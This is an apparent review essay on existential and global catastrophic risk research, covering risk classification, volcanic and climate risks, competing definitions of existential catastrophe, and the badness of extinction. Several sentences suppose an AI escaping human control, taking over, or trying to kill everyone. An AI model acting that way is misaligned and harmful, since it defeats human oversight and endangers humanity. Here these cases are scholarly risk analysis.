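Avin, Wintle and colleagues come closer to a way of choosing in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018). For each scenario, they ask which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why nobody prevented it. For example, an asteroid could cause a global catastrophe if humanity could not deflect it and the impact threw up dust that spread through the atmosphere and blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests.

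When Avin and colleagues compared eight scenarios in this way, they found that an asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could all cause famine by blocking sunlight. A way to produce food without much sunlight would therefore help in all three, and may deserve more money than people studying only one of them would give it. They add that cost, effectiveness and probability matter too. Their third question can also distinguish cases that look alike. A pandemic that spreads because nobody monitored livestock calls for different remedies from one that starts with a laboratory leak.

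In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, Kuhlemann (2019) tried to explain why researchers neglect slow risks. "Sexy" risks, such as an asteroid strike or an AI takeover, begin suddenly, belong to a recognisable discipline and involve impressive technology. "Unsexy" risks build up gradually and result mostly from ordinary human behaviour. They cross so many disciplines that no institution is responsible for them, and people adjust to each small deterioration until it seems normal.

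This mechanism is plausible, but Kuhlemann's main example, overpopulation, is a poor one. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion. Responses to population growth have also done serious harm, as when India sterilised millions of people in 1976, many of them under pressure. Slow risks are also not always neglected. Climate change has most of the features of an unsexy risk, yet the world spends over a trillion dollars a year on it, far more than on preventing an AI takeover. Kuhlemann's explanation fits the early priorities of existential-risk researchers better than those of governments.

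### A moderate eruption and a super-eruption

Volcanologists measure eruptions on a scale from 0 to 8, with each step usually meaning about ten times as much erupted material. Existential-risk researchers had mostly studied eruptions at the top of the scale. In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argued that eruptions between 3 and 6 could also have global effects if they happened in certain places.

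The size of a volcanic eruption is a poor guide to its economic effects. In 2010 ash from Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, closed much of Europe's airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was a hundred times as large but cost only about $740 million in 2021 prices. Pinatubo was worse by death toll, since it killed hundreds of people and the Icelandic ash killed nobody directly.

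Mani and colleagues identified seven "pinch points" where important infrastructure lies close to volcanoes. One is northern Taiwan, where the Tatun volcanoes stand at the edge of Taipei. When Mani and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made more than 90% of the world's most advanced computer chips. Thick ash could close the port TSMC uses and cut power to its factories, which would leave makers of cars and computers on other continents short of chips.

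The Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, is another pinch point. At least 17 undersea communication cables pass through it. In 2006 an earthquake near Taiwan set off underwater landslides that cut nine cables, and Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communication capacity. Eleven ships took 49 days to repair the damage. A volcano could set off similar landslides.

A super-eruption would rate at least 8 on the scale and eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Its ash could cover entire continents, according to *No Place to Hide*, a recent paper on how well different regions could withstand global catastrophes. The table compares a super-eruption with a moderate eruption near Taipei.

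| | Moderate eruption near Taipei | Super-eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Ash over northern Taiwan | Ash over a continent, and years of cooling worldwide |
| Exposure | Taipei's port, power lines and airspace | Farms almost everywhere |
| Vulnerability | One company makes most of the best chips | The world stores only a few months' food |
| Helpful response | Stocks of chips and factories elsewhere | Food reserves, rationing and food that needs little sunlight |
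| Harmful response | Hoarding chips | Banning food exports |
| Plausible worst result | A worldwide recession | Mass famine and perhaps the collapse of civilisation |

*Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* uses the term "global catastrophic risk" loosely. It cites a model in which a large eruption in Java, at 6 on the scale, closes airspace across the region and costs the world up to $2.5 trillion over five years. That is only about half of one per cent of what the world produces in that time, and the scenario is very far from killing a tenth of humanity. By contrast, *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* concludes that a super-eruption could cause irreversible collapse or even human extinction in the worst case.

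The earlier focus on super-eruptions made sense for anyone concerned with extinction. The analysis of moderate eruptions is more useful for deciding what to do, because companies can spread out their factories even though nobody can stop an eruption. TSMC has since opened plants in Japan and the United States, for reasons unrelated to the Tatun volcanoes.

Comparisons between the two approaches often go wrong because the approaches use different definitions. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, contrast an estimated chance of up to one in six for a "civilization-threatening" eruption this century with Ord's figure of one in ten thousand. The first figure is the chance of an eruption at least as big as Tambora's in 1815. Ord estimated the chance that an eruption will destroy humanity's potential, which Tambora did not come close to doing.

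### Climate change as a test case

Founders of the field usually asked whether climate change could kill everyone, and most answered that it almost certainly could not. Kemp and colleagues ask how much it adds to the total risk of extinction. They call something an "extinction threat" if it is a plausible and significant contributor to that total, even if it could never cause extinction alone.

They give four reasons for concern:

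- Climate change played a part in the collapse of some past societies and in every one of the five great mass extinctions.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- It could damage food, water and economies at the same time, until they fail together.
- It could prevent humanity from recovering from something else, such as a nuclear war.

*Climate Endgame* also cites studies of how warming would affect food and people. The yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production in the four largest maize-growing regions rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. With fairly high emissions and population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. These findings are grounds for expecting terrible suffering, but the paper does not estimate how likely any of it is to end in extinction.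 Its main criticism is that scientists have hardly studied the question.

John Halstead, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Climate change & longtermism* (2022), a report published as a supplement to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that warming above 6°C is less likely than scientists used to think. In his view, even extreme warming would not destroy agriculture worldwide, though it would severely harm the poorest countries, and known tipping points would not cause extinction.

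Halstead considered indirect effects too. His best guess, quoted in the *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, is that the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, and he writes, "I struggle to get the risk above 1 in 1,000." The careers charity 80,000 Hours guessed in its *climate change problem profile* that climate change's contribution to other existential risks was at most about 1 in 1,000.

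Figures this small imply that climate change has very little effect on other dangers. If climate change is responsible for 1% of Ord's one-in-six total, because it makes wars or pandemics somewhat more likely, its contribution is about 1 in 600. Someone who accepts both Ord's total and Halstead's best guess has to believe that climate change is responsible for less than a hundredth of one per cent of that total. This is possible, especially since most of Ord's total comes from AI, which a hotter climate may hardly affect. But it is a strong claim about politics that evidence about crops and temperatures can't establish.

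Kemp and colleagues don't say how large a contribution to extinction risk must be to count as "significant", and they admit that the word is ambiguous. Without a threshold or an estimate, almost anything that weakens societies could qualify as an extinction threat.

### Do Ord's "risk factors" already cover this?

Defenders of the founding approach can reply that Ord's concept of a risk factor already covers indirect effects. Ord measures a risk factor by comparing the current total risk with what the total would be if the factor were as small as possible.

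His main example is war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if everyone knew no such war would happen. A tenth of 1 in 6 is about 1 in 60, which is more than fifteen times the risk he assigned to nuclear war. A great-power war could also speed up the development of dangerous weapons and end cooperation on other threats.

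This reply refutes the claim that the founders' concepts leave no room for indirect effects, but the pluralists have a stronger case about how people use those concepts. Readers remember Ord's table of probabilities, which lists hazards, and Cooke complains that some effective altruists use it to guide their careers without examining how the catastrophes would happen. Adding great-power war to the table wouldn't work, because the other rows already include its effects.

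Ord's method also requires an estimate of the total risk in a hypothetical world. For a factor with many effects, such as climate change, that estimate may be little more than a guess. Anyone who wants to compare indirect risks, including the pluralists, faces this difficulty.

### Sudden and accumulative risks from AI

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh made a similar distinction for AI in a 2025 paper. A decisive risk leads to an abrupt catastrophe, for instance when a superintelligence escapes human control. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyber attacks, surveillance and economic disruption. These weaken institutions and people's trust in one another until society collapses after a shock that a healthier one would have survived.

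Liu and colleagues had already described how one AI system could affect several risks at once. Advanced surveillance might help catch a terrorist making a pathogen, but it could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. It could even reveal where a nuclear state hides its missiles, which would tempt a rival to strike first.

The distinction matters for policy because technical methods for controlling a superintelligence would do little about accumulative risks, and such methods would still be needed even if there were rules against surveillance. It also makes the division between AI's present harms and its existential risks less sharp, since some present harms could be early stages of a catastrophe. But anyone who argues that harms could accumulate into a catastrophe has to explain why societies would fail to adapt over the years and could not recover afterwards, since people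 have lived through long periods of propaganda, unemployment and distrust without civilisation ending.

### Are the models any use?

Critics of the pluralists complain that if everything is connected, nobody can test the theory or decide what to do. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them together, each is less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will. Similarly, trade protects a country from a bad harvest at home but exposes it to a crisis abroad. The theory explains why connections can both help and hurt, but a government choosing whether to import more grain needs to know which effect is larger.

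Simpler methods have not given reliable answers either. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates of how probable various catastrophes are. Two used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Researchers can at least test parts of a complex model against smaller events. Kemp and colleagues suggest adapting models of the 2007–2008 financial crisis, for instance, and researchers could check a model of food trade against the export bans of 2008.

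The other worry is that direct threats of extinction may be neglected. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk" and take the death of 10% of humanity as a rough benchmark. Food reserves could save hundreds of millions of people in a disaster of that size, but they would be little help against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018), argue that the field has room for both kinds of research. Researchers can study both, but they still have to compete for grants.

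People who care mainly about extinction also have good reason to study combinations of risks. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that many familiar dangers could cause a global catastrophe but probably would not kill everyone on their own. When an asteroid hit the Earth 66 million years ago, life was already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions in India. If human extinction would probably take several disasters, assessing each one separately will underestimate the danger.

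### How much has changed since 2020?

The pluralists have produced a substantial body of work. *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), an introduction edited at Cambridge, covers justice, science governance and societal collapse as well as particular hazards. Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* followed in 2024 and includes both Liu's and Avin's papers.

Some of these researchers also used their methods to explore the future of their own field. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) used ParEvo, in which participants write short instalments of stories about the future. In each round they choose which existing story to continue, so some branch and others die out. The participants then evaluated the results. Conflict and reconciliation became a main theme, and the organisers concluded that the field needed ways to resolve disputes and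 a clearer idea of what would count as progress. Such exercises reveal what participants hope and fear but can't predict what will happen.

Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) brought the approach to a wider public. Drawing on the history of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, Kemp argues that "Goliaths", large societies in which a few people dominate the rest, become fragile as elites take more for themselves. War, disease or a change of climate may then make them collapse. Many ordinary people were healthier after such a collapse, but Kemp thinks a global one would be far worse because states now have nuclear weapons and few people can grow their own food. The book explains why vulnerability increases, which a list of hazards can't do. It is less certain that this explanation applies to the modern world, and *Climate Endgame*, of which Kemp was the lead author, warned against drawing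 quick lessons from premodern societies.

Governments and international bodies have shown some interest. *What could go wrong* describes a 2023 report by the United Nations disaster office on hazards that could escalate into global or existential catastrophes when combined with certain vulnerabilities. The same office helped commission the review by Sundaram and Mani, who call the work of Liu, Avin and their colleagues influential. Both reviewers work at the Cambridge centre, and Mani wrote one of the papers they praise, so they are not neutral judges.

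Other evidence suggests that practice has changed less than the literature. A 2022 US law requires the government to assess global catastrophic risks, but its examples are the familiar list of pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in Africa contributed about 1% of the publications on existential and global catastrophic risk, and those in South America about 3%. They also report that most international rules still deal with one hazard or class of hazards at a time. A treaty bans biological weapons, for example, but nothing comparable covers the world's dependence on a few crops, cables and chip factories.

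## What should count as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom and Ord count a permanent world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but not a plague from which humanity recovers. Critics agree that both would be terrible but doubt that anyone can sort disasters this way without first deciding what kind of future humanity should have.

### Three definitions

Bostrom's 2013 classification measures the loss by technological maturity, while Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, does not specify a measure. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had instead defined an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where value means whatever we care about.

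"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" argues that counting only extinction as an existential catastrophe is too narrow. In its example, a totalitarian regime uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a volcanic eruption ruins farming and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, although humanity lost most of its future when the regime took power.

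Cotton-Barratt and Ord then added a slight chance of escape to the scenario. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, so if people did escape, the takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe, even though it was the sort of event to prevent. A definition based on the loss of expected value avoids this problem, because a slight chance of recovery preserves only a little of that value. An escape would then be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future.

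Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, made the test more exact by comparing the expected value an event destroys with the expected value that immediate, painless human extinction would destroy. The event counts as an existential catastrophe if the first loss is more than some large fraction of the second, perhaps 50% or 90%. Suppose extinction would reduce the expected value of the future from 100 to 0. A dictatorship that reduced it to 1 would count at either threshold, while climate damage that reduced it to 40 would count only at the 50% threshold.

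Greaves argues that Ord's definition also amounts to one based on expected value once "potential" is defined precisely. "Potential" could mean the best future still possible, but a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling leaves that future possible. It could mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, but people fear permanent dictatorship precisely because they don't expect humanity to act well. The remaining candidate is expected value, and Greaves would rather use that term explicitly.

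Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent and the event itself to cause it. If people learn that a regime they hoped to overthrow is unshakeable, their outlook gets much worse, but the catastrophe happened when the regime took power.

### The billion-year society

Cremer and Kemp's example of a just, sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major new technology separates these definitions.

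| Definition | Is the society an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| Technological maturity never reached | Yes |
| Long-term potential destroyed | Yes, if it has given up new technology irrevocably; no, if later generations could change their minds |
| Large fraction of expected value lost | Depends on what one values and what one expected otherwise |
| Human extinction | No, for as long as it lasts |

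Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, "an irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress" would be an existential catastrophe (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). A society that could repeal its ban on new technology would still have its potential, even if it never used it.

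Under the expected-value definition, two people can agree on all the facts and reach opposite answers. A total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's 2013 figures would have expected 10⁵⁰ lives before the society arose but would count only 10¹⁶ in it, so all but one part in 10³⁴ of the future's expected value is lost. Someone else may think that a fair, sustainable world is the best possible future, and that humanity has an even chance of reaching one and will otherwise die out. For that person, the future's expected value doubles once the society is securely established, which makes this a eucatastrophe.

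Even the extinction definition needs a value judgement, because everything dies out eventually and Greaves therefore limits it to "premature" extinction. A society that could not save itself from the warming sun would die out when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, in roughly a billion years. That is about a thousand times as long as a typical species lasts, but very short compared with the trillions of years for which some stars will shine.

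Critics find Bostrom's answer damaging because it means that a field that claims to protect humanity opposes a world many people would be proud to leave to their descendants. They find it especially damaging because maxipok treats that world like extinction.

Ord defends the general idea by comparing humanity to a child whose parents choose not to educate it. The child doesn't suffer immediately but loses a great deal later. This is a good reply to the view that a catastrophe must involve visible suffering. But we know what education is worth because many people have been educated, whereas nobody has lived in a technologically mature civilisation. Members of a society that refused such a future might also understand what they were refusing and have good reasons. The best argument against their choice is that it would bind everyone born after them, though a decision to turn humanity into something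 else could be just as hard to reverse.

One of Bostrom's own definitions gives a more welcome answer. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) discusses Bostrom's chart of risks, on which an existential risk is "transgenerational" in scope and "terminal" in intensity. Bostrom explained in 2002 that a terminal disaster destroys its victims or cripples them so badly that they can no longer live as they aspire to. By that definition, people who aspired to live simply and did so for a billion years would not be victims of a terminal disaster.

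### Can "potential" be neutral?

Ord's definition seems to avoid the problem with technological maturity because it doesn't say which futures are good. Cremer and Kemp reply that his examples still assume his values. One example is the permanent collapse of civilisation, by which he means a return to life without farming. They find no explanation for why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should find such a future abhorrent.

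Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that a humanity reduced "forever to the status of foragers" would have only very meagre options. He could defend this without being fond of technology, since people in an industrial society can still choose to forage, while foragers have no way to deflect an asteroid. But industrial societies can also choose nuclear war, so having more options is better only if enough of them are worth having.

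Cremer and Kemp also think Ord has his steps in the wrong order. He wants humanity to become safe first and then work out what its potential is. They argue that nobody can identify threats to a potential that nobody has defined, and that becoming safe already involves choosing between values. Some people see slowing down technology as caution, while a transhumanist sees it as a threat to humanity's future. Even Covid, a much smaller crisis, divided people who agreed that the virus was dangerous.

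They prefer Bostrom's wording in one respect. Readers can see that he values technological maturity and can object to it, whereas Ord's term "potential" may carry the same commitment without even the author noticing. Readers can also read their own hopes into the word, which helps explain why Ord's definition appeals to people who would reject Bostrom's.

Their last complaint is that the definitions are too vague for risk assessment, because nobody specifies how severe the loss must be or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. Ord acknowledges that he leaves the thresholds vague, and requires only that the greater part of our potential is gone and "very little remains". Greaves thinks a vague threshold suits a vague concept. That is reasonable in philosophy, but it is a problem when researchers publish probabilities. Two teams could agree on how likely every scenario is and still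 report different levels of existential risk, because one counts a 60% loss of potential as an existential catastrophe and the other does not.

Cremer and Kemp also ask how probable an event must be to count as an existential risk. A definition doesn't need to include such a threshold, just as a definition of a house fire doesn't need to include how likely one is.

### The Long Reflection

Ord's main reply is a three-stage plan. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It should then begin a Long Reflection, a period of public discussion about what to do with its future, and only afterwards try to achieve its potential.

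Existential security is harder to reach than it sounds. As Ord explains in passages that *What is existential security* reproduces, a constant risk of 1% per century would give humanity only about 100 more centuries on average. If the risk began at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be:

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90%

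Ord told Fitch that the Long Reflection might last for centuries and that people could join in or get on with other projects. Participants would discuss questions such as how to govern other planets and whether all humans should continue to share certain qualities. Until then, he wants humanity to stay "pluripotent", like a seed that could still develop in many ways.

People can try to prevent extinction before they agree on which future is best, because extinction would remove every future that anyone might want. Similarly, a lifeguard can save a child from drowning without knowing what the child will do as an adult. This partly answers the complaint that we must know humanity's potential before we can protect it.

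The answer works less well when a disaster removes only some futures. The billion-year society keeps many good options and gives up many others, so we have to weigh them to judge whether most of humanity's potential has gone. Suppose the Long Reflection ended with a decision to stop developing technology for ever. Whether this fulfilled humanity's potential or destroyed it would depend on whether the decision was wise, and we can't judge that from Ord's definition without a view about what is good.

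The plan also requires people to choose between values before they reach safety. They have to decide which regimes are dystopian before they can prevent them. They may also have to stop anyone from settling space before the discussion ends, which would mean overruling people who have already made up their minds.

Some versions of the plan also assume a high level of technology. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with "far greater technological power than we have now". He wants to lock in as little as possible and to pursue only what seems good on almost any moral view, such as more empathy, cooperation, time to think and higher IQ. Members of the billion-year society might therefore have to become much more like posthumans before they could help decide whether to become posthuman.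 Ord's account to Fitch requires less.

Keeping options open is not neutral for people who care most about preventing suffering, either. The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, responds to the argument that humanity should survive and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. He says that if careful, compassionate people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the terrible outcomes. He worries more about futures in which such people never gain control, and preventing extinction from causes other than AI does little about those. He still accepts keeping options open as one reason to prevent extinction.

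### Separate names for separate questions

Cremer and Kemp would divide the subject into four:

- **Extinction ethics** asks how good or bad human extinction would be.
- **Existential ethics** asks which forms of society are good, now and in the distant future.
- **The study of catastrophic risks** asks what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are.
- **The study of extinction risks** asks what makes human extinction more likely, including through lesser catastrophes.

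Scientists could then estimate the chance of a deadly pandemic without agreeing on what the long-term future should look like. Cremer and Kemp accept that the divisions will overlap, because judging whether a safety measure is proportionate requires some idea of a good society.

Permanent dictatorship fits this scheme poorly. Whether a regime could last forever is a factual question about politics and technology, but such a regime might not cause extinction or mass death. Cremer and Kemp suggest that philosophers begin by identifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject. Researchers could then study how likely those dystopias are, which would cover much of what the scheme leaves out.

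*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests dividing existential risk into extinction, collapse, flawed realisation and plateauing. Its author thinks many more moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction and collapse than to prevent a plateau. This division would make the billion-year society much less awkward for the field, because a transhumanist could regret it as a plateau without putting it in the same category as nuclear extinction.

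In a 2019 paper in the journal *Inquiry*, Torres compared five definitions and recommended choosing one to suit the audience. Torres thought "human extinction or civilizational collapse" was best for the public, while defining it as a significant loss of expected value might do more to establish the field as a serious academic subject. Torres soon became more critical, and in a comment on Convergence Analysis's post linked to another paper, which criticised the "radical utopianism" behind the most prominent definition.

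### What happened to "one in six"

Using different definitions for different audiences fails when one audience reads what was written for another. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. His figure also includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia, and he did not publish a separate total for extinction.

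The difference could be large. If half of the AI catastrophes in his one-in-ten estimate left people alive but permanently powerless, the chance of extinction from all causes would be at most about one in nine. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because extinction would kill all eight billion of them, while a permanent dictatorship might kill relatively few.

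Researchers get confused too. Convergence Analysis quotes a paper on pandemics that gives a one-in-ten-thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Beard and colleagues could not tell for certain whether this meant that one in ten thousand such pandemics would cause extinction or only carry some risk of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had recommended in 2015 that people say "extinction risk" whenever that is what they mean.

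### What researchers would study

The definition also affects which subjects belong in the field. The table applies each definition strictly, although researchers can always study a lesser disaster as a possible cause of a greater one.

| Subject | Technological maturity | Long-term potential | Expected value | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A virus that kills everyone | Include | Include | Include, if extinction would be very bad | Include |
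| A war that kills five billion, after which the survivors rebuild | Drop | Drop | Depends on how much future people count | Drop |
| A permanent, brutal world dictatorship | Include | Include | Include | Drop |
| Conscious machines with excellent lives replace humans | Drop | Drop | Depends on how much the machines' lives count | Include |

The extinction definition gives researchers the clearest task. *Extinction of the human species*, for example, largely limits itself to the questions of what could kill everyone and how likely that is. Researchers who asked only those questions would still study the eruption in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's story, but would have no reason to study the regime unless it made extinction more likely. Pluralists would object even more to leaving out the war that kills five billion, but they could cover it by studying global catastrophic risks as well.

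## Whether extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that kills billions

If a war that killed five billion people were nearly as bad as extinction, excluding it from the definition of existential catastrophe would be only a matter of labels. But if extinction would be a million times worse, preventing the war deserves very little money compared with preventing extinction.

### Parfit's three outcomes

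Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, a book that reshaped moral philosophy, compared three outcomes:

1. Peace
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit expected most people to think that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and extinction. He thought the second difference was "very much greater", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

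The table shows the lives lost at each step, starting from today's population of eight billion. The second row adds Bostrom's low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives and assumes that the survivors of the 99% war recover fully.

| Lives that count | From peace to the 99% war | From the 99% war to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 7.92 billion | 80 million |
| People alive now and 10¹⁶ future people | 7.92 billion | About 10¹⁶ |

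Losing the last 1% of humanity is a ninety-ninth as bad as losing the first 99% if only present people count, but about 1.3 million times as bad if future people count too. The political scientist Matthew Rendall quotes a similar estimate, "something like a million times worse".

A war that kills five billion people is more than 60% as bad as extinction if we count only deaths. If we also count 10¹⁶ future lives that extinction would prevent, the war is one two-millionth as bad, and lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth no more than lowering the probability of extinction by one in 200 million.

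These figures depend heavily on whether the survivors recover. If one such war in a thousand left survivors who never rebuilt and soon died out, the expected loss would be 10¹³ future lives, or 2,000 times the number killed. A total utilitarian would then have a strong reason to prevent the war, but mostly because it might lead to extinction.

Parfit thought people who see little value in a sum of happiness could agree with him. They might care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries. This is a reason to think extinction much worse than a war that kills 99% of people, but it gives no figure like 1.3 million.

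### What people judge

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about most people. They lowered the share killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible, and did not specify the kind of catastrophe. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. These participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying. The table gives the share who chose the second difference, which the researchers counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

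| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | | |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | | |
| Participants read a reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | | |
| Any survivors' descendants have a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

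In the two public samples, every difference from the plain version was statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the victims and neglect long-term consequences. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction, but the results do not show that they would agree with him after careful thought. Participants who got the reminder also read that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people, which the plain version left open. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans disagreed with him. In the last version, participants were asked to assume a future without war, crime or depression, but a separate American sample expected the future to be only about as good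 as the present.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a later set of studies, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how much priority preventing extinction should get. About two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants said extinction within the next century would be bad. Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

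The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said the chance would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. Neglect of future people can't fully explain why these thresholds are so high, since a 5% chance of everyone dying already means 400 million expected deaths among people alive today.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but these participants gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. A 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value had no effect on priorities either. People may hold these priorities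 for reasons that expected-value calculations do not address, though one short lesson is a weak test of that.

### Other reasons to mind extinction

Several philosophers have asked what would be wrong with extinction if the absence of future people is not itself a loss.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns responded in 2017 using contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist cannot reject anything, so she argued that causing extinction is wrong only because of its effects on existing people, such as early death and physical or psychological suffering. On this view, extinction is worse than the 99% war almost entirely because it also kills the last 80 million people. If everyone freely chose not to have children, extinction might wrong nobody.

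Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), pointed out how much living people depend on later generations existing. He asked readers to imagine that they will die peacefully in old age but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days later. He thought that many activities, such as seeking a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless, and that even reading or music might give less pleasure. This dependence is a strong reason to fear a slow extinction that people can see coming, such as one caused by worldwide infertility. It applies less well to Parfit's war, because if everyone dies at once, nobody has to live without a future. Scheffler later added that people also have reasons to regret a sudden end, because they love humanity and want what they value to last.

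In 2020 Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard argued that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong people in the past. Earlier generations gave up their lives and livelihoods for the good of later ones, and their sacrifices would be worth less if a later generation chose extinction. A war that killed 99% of people would not have this effect if the survivors carried on. But this duty to the past, like the ones Ord describes, is hard to weigh against present lives, and no one would breach it if an unavoidable asteroid killed everyone.

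Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists reasons for denying that a future without humanity would be catastrophic, including the possibility that our descendants would suffer. David Benatar, one of the philosophers he cites, thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar would welcome a gradual, voluntary end to humanity, but not a war that killed everyone.

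Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, seems to make the size of the future unimportant. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this depends on who else is in the average. Suppose N other lives have average well-being z, and n future people would each have well-being w. Adding the future people changes the average by:

n(w − z) / (N + n)

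If N is much larger than n, the gain is almost exactly proportional to n, so doubling the number of future people doubles the gain. N could be that large if the average includes every animal that has ever lived, since quintillions of insects and other animals are alive at any time. If the average includes only the roughly 100 billion humans born so far, 10¹⁶ future people would far outnumber them, and doubling that number would hardly change the gain. For an average utilitarian, how bad human extinction would be therefore depends on whether insects count in the average.

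Cremer and Kemp accept that duties to other generations are reasons to care about extinction, but deny that these duties support strong longtermism. The arguments of Scheffler, Kaczmarek and Beard are consistent with that view. If they are right, extinction is worse than its death toll alone would suggest, but a catastrophe that kills billions is still not negligible.

### Thorstad's model

Even people who count every future life may be wrong to expect 10¹⁶ of them, because humanity would have to survive for a billion years to reach that number. If the risk of extinction stayed at one in six per century, the chance of lasting even 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million.

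In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad worked out what this does to the value of preventing extinction. His simplest model, which he took from Ord, assumes that each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century and every one before it, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

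If r is Ord's one in six, the whole future is worth 5v, or five centuries.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The expected value of the future rises to v(1 − (1 − f)r)/r, a gain of fv. A 10% cut would lower the risk from 16.7% to 15% and raise the value of the future from 5v to 5.1v. Removing this century's risk completely would add only v, the value of one century, because humanity would face the same risk in the next.

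The result does not depend on the size of the risk, so halving a risk of 20% is worth no more than halving a risk of 2%. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.06v when the risk is one in six but 0.5v when it is 2%, because there is less to gain by surviving into a more dangerous future.

This greatly shrinks the gap in Parfit's comparison. If eight billion people live in each century, a future worth five centuries contains 40 billion expected lives. The difference between extinction and a war that kills 99% of people is then about five times the difference between that war and peace, instead of 1.3 million times. Thorstad's model therefore removes the basis for saying that hardly anything matters besides extinction risk, but extinction risk still matters, because even a tenth of a century is worth 800 million lives.

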